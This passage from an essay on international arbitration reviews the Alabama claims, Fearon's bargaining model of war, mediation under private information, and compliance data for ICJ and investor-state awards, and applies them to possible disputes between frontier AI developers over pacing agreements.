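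Without arbitration, the grievance would therefore most likely have stayed open for years, and the Americans could have used it against Britain the next time Britain was at war. Even so, the tribunal got each government to do something it had refused to do by itself, and neither had to tell its public that it had given in to the other. Britain would not pay a negotiated sum in 1871, but it paid an award in 1873. The United States would not withdraw the indirect claims, but it let the arbitrators dismiss them.

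The *Alabama* case shows that a government can change its mind about honour, and that arbitration can settle a serious quarrel between countries that distrust each other. The arbitration succeeded partly because the two sides agreed on the rules and on a loss that both could bear, though the governments and arbitrators had to work out both agreements during the dispute. Two governments could try the same approach after an AI system in one country did serious damage in the other. They could negotiate a standard of care for that incident without admitting that the standard had been law at the time, exclude the most extreme claims for damages, and let arbitrators decide the rest.

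### Clear law as a focal point

One famous case cannot show how often law helps. In *Does International Law Promote the Peaceful Settlement of International Disputes?*, Huth, Croco and Appel (2011) looked for a pattern in territorial disputes from 1945 to 2000. Their explanation uses the idea of a focal point, which the economist Thomas Schelling introduced in 1960. Schelling asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Many chose Grand Central Station. It was no better a meeting place than others, but each person could guess that the other would think of it too.

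Governments that disagree about a border have a similar problem. Both may prefer a range of possible lines to continued conflict, but each prefers different lines within that range, so each holds out. Huth and colleagues call this a distribution problem, and argue that law helps to solve it when the relevant legal principles are unambiguous and clearly favour one side. Both leaders can then predict roughly what a court would decide. The leader with the better claim has a reason to insist on it, and the other has less hope of getting more by waiting. A leader who gives way can also tell people at home that the law required it.

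Huth and colleagues tested this on three outcomes: whether states tried to change the existing border by negotiation or by force, whether they reached a final settlement, and whether they chose arbitration or a court over talks between themselves. They report strong and consistent support for their hypotheses. *Bringing Law to the Table* (Huth, Croco and Appel, 2013) covers every negotiated settlement of a territorial dispute over the same period. States with a strong legal advantage were more likely to get favourable terms, and those without a strong legal claim were more likely to get unfavourable ones. Law therefore seems to affect the result even when no judge is involved.

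These disputes were about land, which governments rarely treat as a minor matter. Davis and Morse (2018), in *Protecting Trade by Legalizing Political Disputes*, used the same data to work out how often such disputes reach the ICJ. They counted 82 territorial disputes between 1960 and 2000, and states filed cases relating to 18 of them, or 22 percent. Davis and Morse find this surprisingly high for a court that cannot hear a case without both sides' consent and cannot enforce its judgments. The figure is evidence against the view that states send only trivial matters to court. However, it counts filings, and a state can file a case, as Guyana did, when the other side never wanted one and may not obey the judgment.

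If both sides in a dispute can predict the judgment, they could agree to it straight away and save years of legal fees, so it is puzzling that clear law would send states to court. McDowell (2018) partly explains this in *Law, Settlement Failure, and the Timing of Litigation in Interstate Territorial Disputes*. He found that failed attempts at a settlement predicted proposals to litigate, especially when the legal arguments were clear, but that clear arguments alone did not. States apparently try to settle first and turn to the law when they are stuck. McDowell also found that the clarity of the law mattered more than which side it favoured, whereas Huth and colleagues argue that the law provides a focal point only if it is clear and favours one side.

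States can also have other motives for going to court. Davis and Morse studied more than 190 countries from 1960 to 2013 and found that states were more likely to file ICJ cases against important trading partners. They think governments do this to stop a dispute from damaging trade. They also cite earlier research by Todd Allee and Paul Huth, who found that governments facing stronger political constraints at home were more likely to choose a court or arbitration over negotiation. A leader may find it easier to lose to judges than to concede to a rival. If so, a judgment can be useful to a government even when its outcome is perfectly predictable.

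None of these studies can completely separate the effect of law from other things that make a dispute easy to settle. For example, a state with a clear legal title has often held the land for a long time, and its neighbour may already have stopped expecting to get it. The researchers also had to judge how strong each side's legal claim was, which is hard to do for an old dispute without being influenced by how it ended. Carter, Wellhausen and Huth (2019) looked at investment instead, in *International Law, Territorial Disputes, and Foreign Direct Investment*. They argue that investors who expect clear law to promote peace should put more money into countries whose disputes have a legal focal point, even before any settlement, and they support this with new data on territorial disputes. But investors might be responding to the same background conditions.

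Clear law can also make a conflict worse. *When Law Deters and When It Provokes Force in Territorial Disputes*, a summary of a 2012 article by Huth, Croco and Appel, reports that states are less likely to start using force when one side has a clear legal advantage. Once a dispute has turned military, though, the state with the better legal claim is more likely to escalate.

Where the law is unclear, leaders have no obvious point to converge on, and new law may only give them more to argue about. In *The Law Behind Dispute Onset*, Yuksel (2024) makes this case for maritime boundaries, arguing that a court ruling that ends one dispute can help start another. No central authority can say conclusively what international law is at a given moment, so a new treaty or judgment at first exists alongside the older rules, and each state can choose the version that gives it the most sea.

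Tribunals have sometimes decided cases without agreed rules, but the focal-point research suggests that the wording of an AI agreement could matter more than the choice of arbitrators. If two developers agreed to a numerical limit on the computing power used in a training run, and could measure it, both would usually know who would win a case, and most disputes might never reach a tribunal. If they agreed only to avoid "unsafe" training, each could sincerely expect to win, and neither would have much reason to back down.

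## The view that an award holds when both sides prefer it to a fight

Carr and Lauterpacht disagreed about how much law can do for two states in a dispute. Other scholars, mostly political scientists and economists, start with what each side could get by ignoring the law. In their view, the loser obeys an award if obeying leaves it better off than fighting would, whether or not the two sides share any rules or values. A tribunal can therefore help rivals who agree on very little, but only if it removes whatever kept them from reaching a deal themselves.

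This view comes from a puzzle about war. War destroys lives and property, so both states would have done better to agree beforehand to whatever outcome the war produced. The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that most explanations of war overlook this. Neither the lack of a world government to stop states from fighting nor each side's expectation of gain is enough to explain a war, because two states that both expect to gain could still avoid the losses by making a deal.

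In his example, two people can keep 100 dollars if they agree how to split it. They can also fight, which costs each 20 dollars and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. A fight is worth 30 dollars to each on average, so both prefer any split that gives each more than 30. These splits make up the bargaining range, the set of outcomes that both sides prefer to a fight.

Fearon found three reasons why rational leaders might still miss a deal inside the range:

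- Private information: each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has reasons to lie about them.
- Commitment problems: one side will later have the power and the motive to break the deal, and the other side knows this.
- Indivisible stakes: nobody can split the prize, and giving all of it to either side falls outside the range.

### When an award holds

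Suppose A and B are arguing over a prize worth 1, and a tribunal awards A the share x, leaving 1 − x for B. If they fought, A would win everything with probability p, and the fight would cost A a share cA of the prize and B a share cB.

A can expect p − cA from a fight, so it obeys the award if x is at least that much. B can expect 1 − p − cB, so it obeys if 1 − x is at least that much, which means that x can be no more than p + cB. The award holds when it satisfies both sides:

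p − cA ≤ x ≤ p + cB

For example, suppose A has a 0.6 chance of winning and fighting reduces each side's expected payoff by 0.15. A then expects 0.45 from fighting and B expects 0.25, so any award that gives A between 0.45 and 0.75 will hold. An award of 0.55 to A will hold even though A is the stronger side and gets less than its chance of winning.

The range of awards that both sides prefer to a fight is as wide as their two costs of fighting added together, here 0.30. Within that range, a tribunal can decide by law alone. Carr complained that courts ignore which side is stronger, but in this example a tribunal can safely do so if the law entitles A to 0.5 or 0.7. If the law entitles A to only 0.3, A does better by fighting, however good the tribunal's reasoning is. Higher costs of fighting widen the range, so more legal answers fall within it.

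Fearon measures the costs of fighting relative to how much each side wants the prize. The more a government cares about winning, the smaller its relative costs and the narrower the range of awards that both sides prefer to a fight. This expresses in quantitative terms Morgenthau's point that rivals cannot tolerate losing what matters most to them.

If two AI developers disagree about a pacing agreement, a fight would usually mean that one of them leaves the agreement and they race. A developer that expects to lose little by racing will accept only a narrow range of awards. Fearon also assumes that leaders would rather have half the prize for certain than an even chance of all or nothing. He doubts that many rulers have preferred the gamble, though Hitler may have. A company might be more willing to gamble if it expects that whichever developer first reaches some level of capability will take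 nearly the whole market.

### Private information

The condition assumes that both sides agree about p. If A and B each think they have an 80 percent chance of winning, A wants at least 0.65 of the prize and B will concede at most 0.35, so no award can satisfy both. Fearon argues that rational leaders with the same facts would make the same estimate. So if they disagree, each must be hiding information, and talking alone can't fix this, because a state gains by appearing strong and determined whether or not it is.

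In July 1914, Russia told Germany's ambassador that it would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia, but Germany's foreign secretary expected bluster. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were about even if Japan attacked at once. He had much better intelligence, but Japan could not show the Russians why it might win without spoiling its plan.

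An arbitrator hearing the dispute between Russia and Japan in 1903 would have learned about their legal claims but not about Japan's war plan. Tribunals can provide information such as whether a state broke a treaty, which Posner and Yoo consider their main use, but they are badly placed to find out who would win a fight. AI developers may have the same difficulty as Japan in proving their strength, because the best evidence of a lead could be an unreleased model or a training method that rivals would copy.

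An outsider who can keep secrets can do more to help. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) compares a mediator, who can only recommend terms, with an arbitrator, who can enforce them. In the paper's model, two sides contest a prize that a war would partly destroy. Each side is either strong or weak and knows only its own strength.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, war destroys a fifth of it, and each side is equally likely to be strong or weak. Two equally matched sides can each expect 40 from fighting. A strong side can expect 64 against a weak one. A strong side that doesn't know its opponent's strength expects 52, the average of 40 and 64, so it would reject an offer of half the prize.

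The outsider meets each side in private and asks whether it is strong. A weak side is tempted to bluff, because strong sides get better terms. To discourage bluffing, the outsider sometimes has to give up when both sides claim to be strong, and leave them to fight. With these numbers, the formulas in the article give the following as the best that each kind of outsider can do:

| The two sides | Arbitrator who can enforce | Mediator who can only recommend |
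|---|---|---|
| Both weak | Half each | Half each |
| One strong, one weak | About 60 to the strong side | 64 to the strong side in 69% of cases, half each in 31% |
| Both strong | Half each in 43% of cases, a fight in 57% | Half each in 43% of cases, a fight in 57% |

A strong side that receives 60 from the arbitrator can tell that its opponent is weak. It would rather fight for 64, and obeys only because the arbitrator can force it to. The mediator can't force it, so she sometimes offers 64, which the strong side has no reason to refuse, and sometimes offers 50. A strong side offered 50 doesn't know whether its opponent is weak or strong. It puts the chance of a weak opponent at 42 percent, which makes fighting worth exactly 50 on average, so it has nothing to gain by refusing. Over many cases against weak opponents, it averages the same 60 that the arbitrator would have given it, and war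 breaks out in 14 percent of disputes with or without the power to enforce.

This works only because the mediator keeps each side's answer secret. If the two sides tell each other directly, a weak side that admits its weakness knows its opponent will exploit it. This makes the weak side more tempted to bluff, so talks have to break down more often to deter bluffing. In this example, direct and honest talks end in war 21 percent of the time. Hörner and colleagues think the value of confidentiality may explain why mediation is so common. Mediators took part in 30 percent of international crises from 1918 to 2001, and in 46 percent of those from 1990 onwards.

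The result depends on what the two sides are hiding. Hörner and colleagues assume that the sides hide their chances of winning. Fey and Ramsay, two political scientists, assumed that the sides hide their costs of fighting, and found no advantage in confidential mediation over direct talks. The mediator in the model is also neutral, with no information of her own and no money to offer.

Most importantly, the third party must be able to walk away. A mediator who keeps looking for a deal whatever the two sides tell her does no better than direct talks. An arbitrator who always imposes a settlement does even worse, because the parties would never agree to take part, as Hörner and colleagues show. With no risk of a breakdown, every weak side claims to be strong, so the arbitrator can't tell which sides are telling the truth. In the example, a strong side would then rather fight, for an expected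 52, than accept arbitration.

Real tribunals are close to that last case. Once the parties have submitted a dispute, arbitrators are supposed to decide it, and Lauterpacht considered it a strength of law that they always can. They also let each side answer the other's evidence and usually give written reasons, so they can't hide what they have learned. The article therefore supports mediation more than arbitration when two rivals disagree mainly about who is stronger. A government could still use both by letting a mediator find the terms in private and asking a tribunal to record them as an award.

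### Commitment problems

If A grows stronger after the award of 0.55, so that its chance of winning a fight rises to 0.8, the range of awards that both sides prefer to a fight moves up to between 0.65 and 0.95. A can now expect 0.65 from fighting, so it rejects an award that it was right to accept before, even though neither side lied and the tribunal made no mistake. The old award would hold only if defying it reduced A's expected gain from fighting by a further 0.10 of the prize, for example through sanctions or a lost reputation.

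B may refuse to cooperate even earlier, because it can foresee this. Fearon studied a version of the model in which A can make a new demand in every period, and B must accept it or fight. Once A's chance of winning has risen to 0.8, A demands 0.95, the most that B will accept. Suppose each period is a year and B values every year at 90 percent of the year before, so that the first year makes up a tenth of the total value. Even if B gets the whole prize in the first year, it gets only 5 percent of it in each later year, for a weighted average of 14.5 percent. B expects 25 percent if it fights at once, so no award covering only the first year can stop it from fighting.

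In general, B fights at once when

δp₂ − p₁ > cB(1 − δ)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning now and later, δ is the value of next year relative to this year, and cB is B's cost of fighting, measured this time in units of one year's prize. In the example, the left side is 0.12 and the right side is 0.015. B fights because it dislikes the peace it would have to accept once A is stronger, not because it fears that A will attack it later.

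An arbitrator who foresaw A's growth could award it 0.70, which lies inside both the old range and the new one. Neither side could then gain from a fight, before or after A grew. But A might take more than its share and leave B to decide whether to fight to get it back. B would expect only 0.05 from that fight, so it would probably let A keep what it took. An award has to lie inside the range to hold, but that doesn't guarantee it will. It is more likely to hold if neither side can break it a little at a time without the other noticing and responding.

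Shifts of this kind are likely in AI. The balance of power between Britain and the United States hardly changed in the sixteen months between the Treaty of Washington and the *Alabama* award. An AI developer could overtake a rival much faster, by finding a more efficient training method or opening a large data centre. If its models also speed up its research, an early lead may grow. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's argument to AI, concludes that private information and especially commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

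Pre-emption is a separate commitment problem, which arises when striking first gives an advantage. In the original example, if A's chance of winning is 0.7 when it attacks first and 0.5 when B does, A will hold back only if the award gives it at least 0.55, and B only if A gets no more than 0.65. The range of awards that both sides prefer to a fight shrinks from 0.30 to 0.10. It disappears once the gap between A's two chances exceeds the two sides' combined costs of fighting.

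Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first has often caused a war by itself. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in that advantage, yet they had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. This is less reassuring about AI, because a new way to disable a rival's data centres might appear, and governments would have no years of experience with it.

Fast change does not always ruin a bargain. B has a reason to fight early only if it expects to fall behind, so the danger is greatest when everyone can see one side pulling ahead. If neither side knows who will be ahead next year, both may welcome an award that protects whichever of them is behind. A better model also affects the range of acceptable awards only if it changes the likely result of a fight, and many improvements would not.

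Fearon points out that the rising side may then gain by giving up some of its new strength, because this removes its rival's reason to attack. A tribunal could order the leading developer to share computing power or access to its models. The parties could also agree to awards that last only a few months, after which the arbitrators would reset the terms. Each review would be a new interest dispute, the kind Carr thought arbitrators could not decide between rivals.

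### Indivisible stakes

Fearon takes indivisible stakes less seriously than the other obstacles because governments can usually add money or concessions on another subject to a deal. France sold Louisiana to the United States, and Russia sold it Alaska. When two sides can't share something, they can take turns or draw lots, as Mafia bosses apparently did with construction contracts. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 grew out of a dispute over which prince would become king of Spain. Two candidates could in theory have alternated, but no one at the time would have accepted that.

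A tribunal can serve as a kind of lottery if neither side can predict its decision, but the loser still has to accept the result. In the original example, if the tribunal awarded the whole prize to one side, the other would get nothing by accepting. By fighting, B could expect 0.25 and A could expect 0.45. For an all-or-nothing award to hold whichever way it went, fighting would have to cost B at least 0.4 and A at least 0.6. Arbitrators therefore have a better chance of making an award that holds if the parties let them order something in between. Even when the question is whether a company may release a model, a tribunal could allow the release after a delay, or to a limited number of users.

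### Political cover at home

So far A and B have each been a single decision-maker, but leaders also have to worry about opponents at home. Suppose A's president could sign a treaty that gives A 0.55 of the prize, but the opposition would call it a surrender. If the political damage lowers the treaty's value to her by 0.12, it is worth 0.43, less than the 0.45 she expects from fighting, and the talks fail. If a tribunal orders the same split, she can blame the tribunal. If that reduces the damage to 0.02, the award is worth 0.53 to her and she obeys it.

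Officials who handle claims by foreign investors face this problem. Daily Jus' *The Settlement Nobody Dares to Sign* (2026) observes that a cheap settlement saves the treasury money, but the official who signs it risks an audit, bad headlines or a later accusation. Paying after an award looks like obeying the law, and the tribunal takes responsibility for the decision.

In *Capacity, Commitment, and Compliance*, the political scientist Beth Simmons (2002) looked for this pattern in territorial disputes. She argues that governments want to settle because an unresolved dispute makes them miss out on other benefits, but that domestic opponents stop some of them from making concessions. Her evidence suggests that these governments are more likely to commit to arbitration. Whether they then comply depends on what they might lose by complying, such as valuable land, and how much refusing might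 damage their reputation with their own citizens and other states.

Allee and Huth (2006), in *Legitimizing Dispute Settlement*, tested the idea on nearly 1,500 rounds of talks over disputed territory. They examined when leaders chose a court or arbitration over talks with the other side, taking account of several possible influences at once. Besides the effect of political constraints at home that Davis and Morse cite, they found that leaders were more likely to choose a legal ruling when the dispute mattered a great deal to the public. Such choices are not especially rare, since governments settled dozens of territorial disputes through arbitration or courts in the twentieth century (Allee and Huth 2006, *The Pursuit of Legal Settlements to Territorial Disputes*).

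The finding about public interest counts against the sceptics' view that states send only minor disputes to tribunals. It does not refute that view, because voters can care passionately about land that the country could easily live without. The study also explains why leaders chose a legal ruling, which is a separate question from whether they obeyed it. Leaders who chose one may already have been more willing to compromise than those who did not.

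Political cover helps only a leader who would accept the terms if she could avoid blame, not one who expects to do better by fighting. It also fails if the public thinks the tribunal was corrupt, as many Venezuelans came to think of the tribunal of 1899. Companies usually need it less because settlement between private parties is, as Daily Jus describes it, a business decision. A frontier AI developer might be an exception, because its chief executive would find it easier to tell investors that an arbitrator had ordered a slowdown than to explain a voluntary one.

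## Does the compliance record show that arbitration works, or that easy disputes are chosen?

Most researchers who check what happened after an award find that the loser usually obeyed it. This is the best evidence that optimists about international law have. Sceptics reply that states mostly submit disputes they can tolerate losing, much as Downs and colleagues argued about treaties. The bargaining view is compatible with both positions. An award that both sides prefer to a fight should hold, but they might have reached the same deal without a tribunal. We can't use a compliance rate to choose between these explanations unless we also know how similar disputes end without a tribunal.

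### Decisions between states

In a 2007 article, the political scientists Sara Mitchell and Paul Hensel reported that states were more likely to carry out settlements over land, rivers and the sea when an international institution had taken part, especially if it made a binding decision. A companion list, *Compliance with ICJ/PCIJ Decisions on Territorial, River, and Maritime Issues* (2007), covers every dispute of these kinds that the International Court of Justice or its predecessor had decided by May 2007. Mitchell and Hensel counted a decision as obeyed if both sides accepted its terms and carried them out, which usually ended the claim.

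Both sides obeyed 25 of the 29 decisions without further litigation, and another three after one side went back to the Court. The only failure was a 1997 judgment about dams on the Danube, which left Hungary and Slovakia to negotiate how to carry out an old treaty. They were still negotiating ten years later. Both sides eventually complied in all nine disputes where neither government was democratic, so the good record does not depend on the parties being democracies.

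However, the list uses a lenient standard for compliance with the Court's judgments. It counts Iceland as having obeyed two 1974 judgments on fishing rights. Iceland had refused to take part in those cases. In 1975 it extended its fishing limit to 200 miles, and its patrol boats began clashing with British frigates.

Other researchers judged some of the same cases more harshly. Webb's *Patience and Perseverance*, a review of compliance with the Court's judgments, describes five decisions after 1986 that earlier studies had marked as less fully obeyed. Mitchell and Hensel's list includes four of them and counts three as obeyed. In one of these, the Court gave Chad a strip of desert that Libya had occupied. Libya withdrew its troops in 1994, but there were later reports that Libyans and Libyan-backed Chadian rebels were still there. In another, El Salvador and Honduras finished marking their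 border in 2006, fourteen years after the judgment, which counts as compliance only if a researcher allows for that long a delay.

Webb summarises four surveys of the Court's whole caseload, by Colter Paulson and Constanze Schulte (both 2004), Aloysius Llamzon (2008) and Heather Jones (2012). All four found that states rarely defy a final judgment. Schulte found a much worse record for the temporary orders that the Court issues while a case is pending. Llamzon and Jones drew their most favourable conclusions from the period after 1986, which excludes the best-known refusal, the United States' rejection of a judgment for Nicaragua that year. Llamzon also suggested that the Court had become more careful about which cases it agreed to hear. If he is right, the Court improved its record partly by avoiding disputes in which a government was likely to defy it.

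More recent judgments have a weaker record. Webb reviews 18 judgments from roughly 2013 to 2023, five of which required no action. States complied fully with five of the other 13 (38 percent), partly with four and not at all with four. Counting partial compliance raises the total to nine out of 13.

Some of these compliance ratings may change. Webb counts Uganda as fully compliant because it had paid the Democratic Republic of the Congo the first of five yearly instalments of 65 million dollars each. She counts a March 2023 judgment, which left Iran and the United States to agree on compensation, as not obeyed because nobody had reported any talks by October. States had decades to carry out the older judgments on Mitchell and Hensel's list, so the drop from 97 to 38 percent exaggerates any real decline in compliance.

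### Awards to foreign investors

States have lost far more cases to foreign investors than to one another. Nearly all the awards to investors order a government to pay money. Compliance is hard to check because neither side has to announce a payment, and the published counts seem to contradict each other.

Emmanuel Gaillard and Ilija Mitrev Penushliski (2020) surveyed 170 awards against the 32 states that investors had sued most often, and found that the state had paid in 85 of them. According to *Compliance with ISDS Awards* (Chernykh, Langford and colleagues, 2022), an attempt to annul the award was still pending in 34 of the other cases, and there was no information about payment in the remaining 51.

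ICSID (2024), the World Bank centre that administers many of these arbitrations, reports that the losing state or investor complied voluntarily or settled in 90 percent of cases. Of 151 awards of damages made by the end of 2021, the loser paid or the two sides settled in 100. The winner went to national courts to collect in 47 and had not tried to collect in four. ICSID calculated the 90 percent from 111 awards, after excluding 40 whose outcome was still unknown or whose winner had not pursued the money. In the remaining 11, national courts got the winner its money in eight and failed to in three.

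Chernykh and colleagues did their own count of 46 awards against 30 states that investors had rarely sued. Several of them then worked on a larger dataset, described in *Compliance politics and international investment disputes* (Strain, Lie and colleagues, 2024). It covers 260 treaty cases that states had lost by the end of 2020, not all of which required the state to pay. The table applies both methods of counting to all four studies. It includes money collected through the courts and leaves out 17 awards in the largest dataset that a court or an ICSID committee later cancelled.

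| Study | Awards | Paid or settled | Not paid | Pending or unknown | Rate among all | Rate where known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaillard and Mitrev Penushliski | 170 | 85 | 0 | 85 | 50% | 100% |
| ICSID | 151 | 108 | 3 | 40 | 72% | 97% |
| Chernykh and colleagues | 46 | 15 | 7 | 24 | 33% | 68% |
| Strain and colleagues | 219 | 101 | 10 | 108 | 46% | 91% |

The counts differ mainly in how they treat cases with missing outcomes. The 2020 survey's compliance rate would rise from 50 to 100 percent if these were left out, because every award not recorded as paid was either pending or unknown. But including them counts any secret payment as a failure to pay. ICSID has fewer unknowns partly because it asked the winners or their lawyers when it could not find public information, while Strain and colleagues used only public sources.

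ICSID's figure of 90 percent leaves out 40 awards. In 36 of those cases, the winner had gone to court, so the loser had evidently not paid voluntarily, though it might still do so later. ICSID's figure for all 151 awards, 66 percent, is therefore a better measure of voluntary compliance.

The compliance rate also depends on how compliance is defined. ICSID counts an award as satisfied if the winner considers itself satisfied, even with part of the money. In 2018, a tribunal ordered Egypt to pay 2.01 billion dollars to Unión Fenosa Gas, whose liquefied gas plant had lost its supply. The two sides settled by agreeing to restart the plant and restructure the company, and Egypt paid nothing directly. Strain and colleagues therefore record "resolved" separately from "paid". Resolved cases, which include settlements and cancelled awards, make up 61 percent of the total.

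Payment is rarely prompt. Chernykh and colleagues found only three awards out of 46 that a state had clearly paid without an attempt to cancel the award or a court case to enforce it. Payment rates also vary widely between states. Argentina has paid in 83 percent of the cases it lost, Venezuela in 12 percent and Spain in 5 percent. *Non-Compliance with Investment Arbitration Awards and State Responsibility* explains that some European governments refuse to pay investors from other EU countries because they consider such awards contrary to EU law. Fifteen of the 33 enforcement cases pending in ICSID's study were of this kind. The study includes no awards made after 2021, and Wolters Kluwer's *Spain Tops the Ranking as the Most Non-Compliant State* points out that it misses later developments.

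The sceptics' strongest evidence in these data is that larger awards go unpaid more often. Strain and colleagues found few unpaid awards below 100 million dollars, but half of those above a billion were unpaid. We would expect this if losing states comply when it costs them little. But the comparison is simple, and a few states with many large awards against them could produce much of the pattern.

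### How a useless tribunal could reach 90 percent

A tribunal could have an excellent compliance record without influencing anyone. Suppose 400 pairs of states each have a dispute. In 200 of the disputes, which are mild, the side with the weaker claim will give way 95 percent of the time. In the other 200, which are bitter, it will give way only 20 percent of the time. The tribunal has no effect on either rate. Governments send it 140 of the mild disputes and ten of the bitter ones, and try to negotiate the rest.

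| How often the weaker side gives way | Mild disputes | Bitter disputes | All disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to the tribunal | 133 of 140 (95%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 135 of 150 (90%) |
| Left to negotiation | 57 of 60 (95%) | 38 of 190 (20%) | 95 of 250 (38%) |

The tribunal made no difference to the success rate among mild disputes or among bitter ones. It appears to have raised the rate from 38 to 90 percent only when the two kinds are counted together.

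Selection can also make an effective tribunal look ineffective. Suppose the tribunal raises compliance in bitter disputes from 20 to 50 percent. If governments turn to it only when talks fail, they might send it 20 mild disputes and 130 bitter ones. Losers would then obey 84 of its 150 awards, or 56 percent, while negotiation would succeed in 185 of the other 250 disputes, or 74 percent. The tribunal would have the lower success rate even though 39 more governments had given way than would have done so without it.

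Governments seem to take both easy and hard disputes to tribunals. McDowell found that states tend to propose litigation after talks have failed, and Allee and Huth found that leaders prefer a legal ruling when the public cares about the disputed land. Both findings suggest that tribunals get harder disputes than average. But states also sue important trading partners more often, and such partners already have reasons to get along. Selection probably inflates the compliance rate when both governments must agree to submit each case, but we can't assume it always does.

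To correct for selection, researchers need to compare disputes that were equally difficult at the start. The surveys of the International Court of Justice can't be used for this comparison because they include only disputes that reached the Court, and Mitchell and Hensel's list has the same limitation. Mitchell and Hensel divide their cases by subject and type of government, which answers the objection that only democracies comply, but not the objection that only governments willing to lose go to court.

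The political scientists Stephen Gent and Megan Shannon came closer to answering this question in 2010. They studied claims over territory, rivers and the sea, and asked what led states to choose a binding method and whether that method ended the claim, which is a stricter test than compliance. States rarely used binding methods, but these ended claims more effectively than the alternatives, even after Gent and Shannon accounted for how states had chosen them. This is the best statistical evidence against the view that tribunals only get easy cases.

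But researchers can adjust only for what they can measure, such as the value of the land or whether the two sides have fought over it. They usually can't tell when a government has privately decided to give up a claim and wants a tribunal to take the blame. Two disputes might look equally bitter in the data even though one is nearly over. In that case the tribunal may still provide political cover, but it would not have changed what the government was willing to accept.

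### Disputes that one side did not want decided

Another test is whether losers comply when the other side took them to a tribunal against their wishes. If the compliance record is good because parties choose easy disputes, losers who were brought there unwillingly should comply much less often than those who agreed to go. In Posner and Yoo's small sample of International Court of Justice cases, losers complied most often when both states had submitted the dispute by special agreement, which fits this prediction.

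Webb reports that earlier studies found little or no connection between how a state had consented and whether it complied, but Paulson found that states willing to appear before the Court were more likely to obey it. The two findings are compatible, because a state can object to the Court's jurisdiction, lose the objection, and then argue its case. Staying away is a stronger sign that a state will not comply. Kenya stayed away in its maritime dispute with Somalia and rejected the judgment in 2021. China did the same in the South China Sea case that the Philippines won in 2016. But Russia, which also stayed away when the Netherlands brought a case over its seizure of the Greenpeace ship *Arctic Sunrise*, later settled. A tribunal ordered it to pay 5.4 million euros in 2017, and the two states agreed on a settlement two years later.

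The Russian and Chinese cases both arose under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Its members accept binding procedures in advance, so one member can often bring a case that another does not want. Webb finds that states appear to have complied with 14 of the 15 final decisions under the convention, all except the one against China. This record is weaker evidence against the sceptics than it first appears, because members may exempt disputes over sea boundaries and military activities, and Webb points out that many of the cases concerned a single technical question, such as how soon a state must release a ship. In some of the others, both governments wanted a decision. Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire promised to carry out the 2017 judgment on their sea boundary, and within a month set up a joint committee to do it.

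Investor cases are a better test of whether unwilling losers comply. A government usually consents to arbitration in a treaty, years before anyone knows what the dispute will be, and the investor then decides whether to sue. The parties can also settle easier cases before the tribunal rules. Of the 1,271 known disputes Strain and colleagues started with, 615 were pending, had been dropped or may have been settled before an award. The remaining awards should therefore come from disputes that were harder than average to settle.

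In the two largest recent studies, between 46 and 72 percent of awards ended with payment or a settlement that satisfied the winner. That is clearly worse than the record on Mitchell and Hensel's list, so consent to the particular case probably explains part of the difference. The rate is still too high to fit the claim that tribunals work only on disputes the loser did not mind losing. But investors can ask courts in many countries to seize a state's property, and most of what they win is money. A government that pays under those conditions might still refuse to give a rival state a province, or to stop training an AI model that its army wants.

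Judges also screen out some disputes. Mitchell and Hensel leave out six because the Court decided it could not hear them. In most of these, the state being sued had not agreed to let the Court decide. The Court turned away Greece's claim against Turkey over the Aegean seabed for this reason in 1978, so nobody knows whether Turkey would have obeyed a judgment for Greece. Leaving such cases out is reasonable when measuring compliance, since there was nothing to comply with, but the count then contains few of the disputes that sceptics have in mind.

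### Managing a conflict or ending it

Even if losers obeyed nearly every award, and the selection of easy disputes did not explain why, the underlying conflicts might continue. In the doctoral thesis *Does Arbitration Solve Conflicts?*, Prawer (2017) uses statistics and historical records to argue that most arbitrations and court cases over territory are attempts to manage a conflict rather than to resolve it. Managing a conflict means containing it without ending it, for example by settling one question while the two states remain rivals.

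Greece's dispute with its northern neighbour shows that a state can be counted as complying with a judgment that didn't settle the underlying conflict. Greece objected to the name Macedonia, which the country shared with a Greek region, and opposed its entry into NATO. In 2011 the International Court of Justice held that opposing its entry broke a promise Greece had made in 1995. Webb counts Greece as having complied in February 2019, when it became the first state to approve the country's membership. But Greece did so only after its neighbour had agreed to become North Macedonia. The court had ruled only on the 1995 promise, and the two governments ended the conflict themselves by negotiating over the name.

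Prawer concludes in the thesis that disputes are more likely to stay resolved if they go through arbitration. But Prawer sees limited prospects for existing arbitration methods to settle territorial disputes between two states, and finds that the standard explanations of why states choose arbitration do not fit the data. Prawer recommends that states agree on a method before disputes arise and rely more on treaties with very large memberships.

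This criticism applies most to the counts that measure only compliance. It applies less to Gent and Shannon's result because they asked whether claims ended. Even so, a claim is only one issue between two governments, and ending it may leave them as hostile as before. That need not matter for every use of arbitration. Two AI developers might ask an arbitrator only to settle a dispute about one training run, and they could obey the award while remaining fierce competitors.

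### What data would settle the question

Researchers would first need a list of all serious disputes, including those that never reached a tribunal. Prawer recommends measuring how hard each dispute is to resolve. The people rating difficulty should not know how the dispute ended, and should use only evidence from before the parties chose a method. Otherwise they may call a dispute easy because a tribunal settled it.

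Knowing each side's last offer before the award would also help. If a government had already offered 90 million dollars and the tribunal ordered it to pay 100 million, its compliance is little evidence that arbitration works. If it had offered nothing and still paid the award, the ruling probably changed its behaviour. Governments and companies normally keep these offers secret, but they could deposit them with a neutral archive that would release them years later.

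Researchers should then check every award at the same intervals, such as one, five and ten years after it is issued, so that an award from 1960 doesn't look better than one from 2020 just because the loser has had longer to comply. They should record late payment, partial payment, settlement and missing information separately.

With these data, the most useful comparison would be between willing and unwilling losers in equally difficult disputes, where the award required much more than the loser had offered. If the unwilling losers obeyed almost as often as the willing ones, and more disputes ended than in similar cases left to negotiation, the selection argument would be much weaker. If they obeyed only small awards, or only when courts could seize their property, the sceptics would be largely right. Frontier AI developers that sign a pacing agreement could collect this evidence from the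 first complaint by logging every accusation and every offer, including those that never reach an arbitrator.

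## Can an arbitrator decide when the parties have not agreed on the rules?

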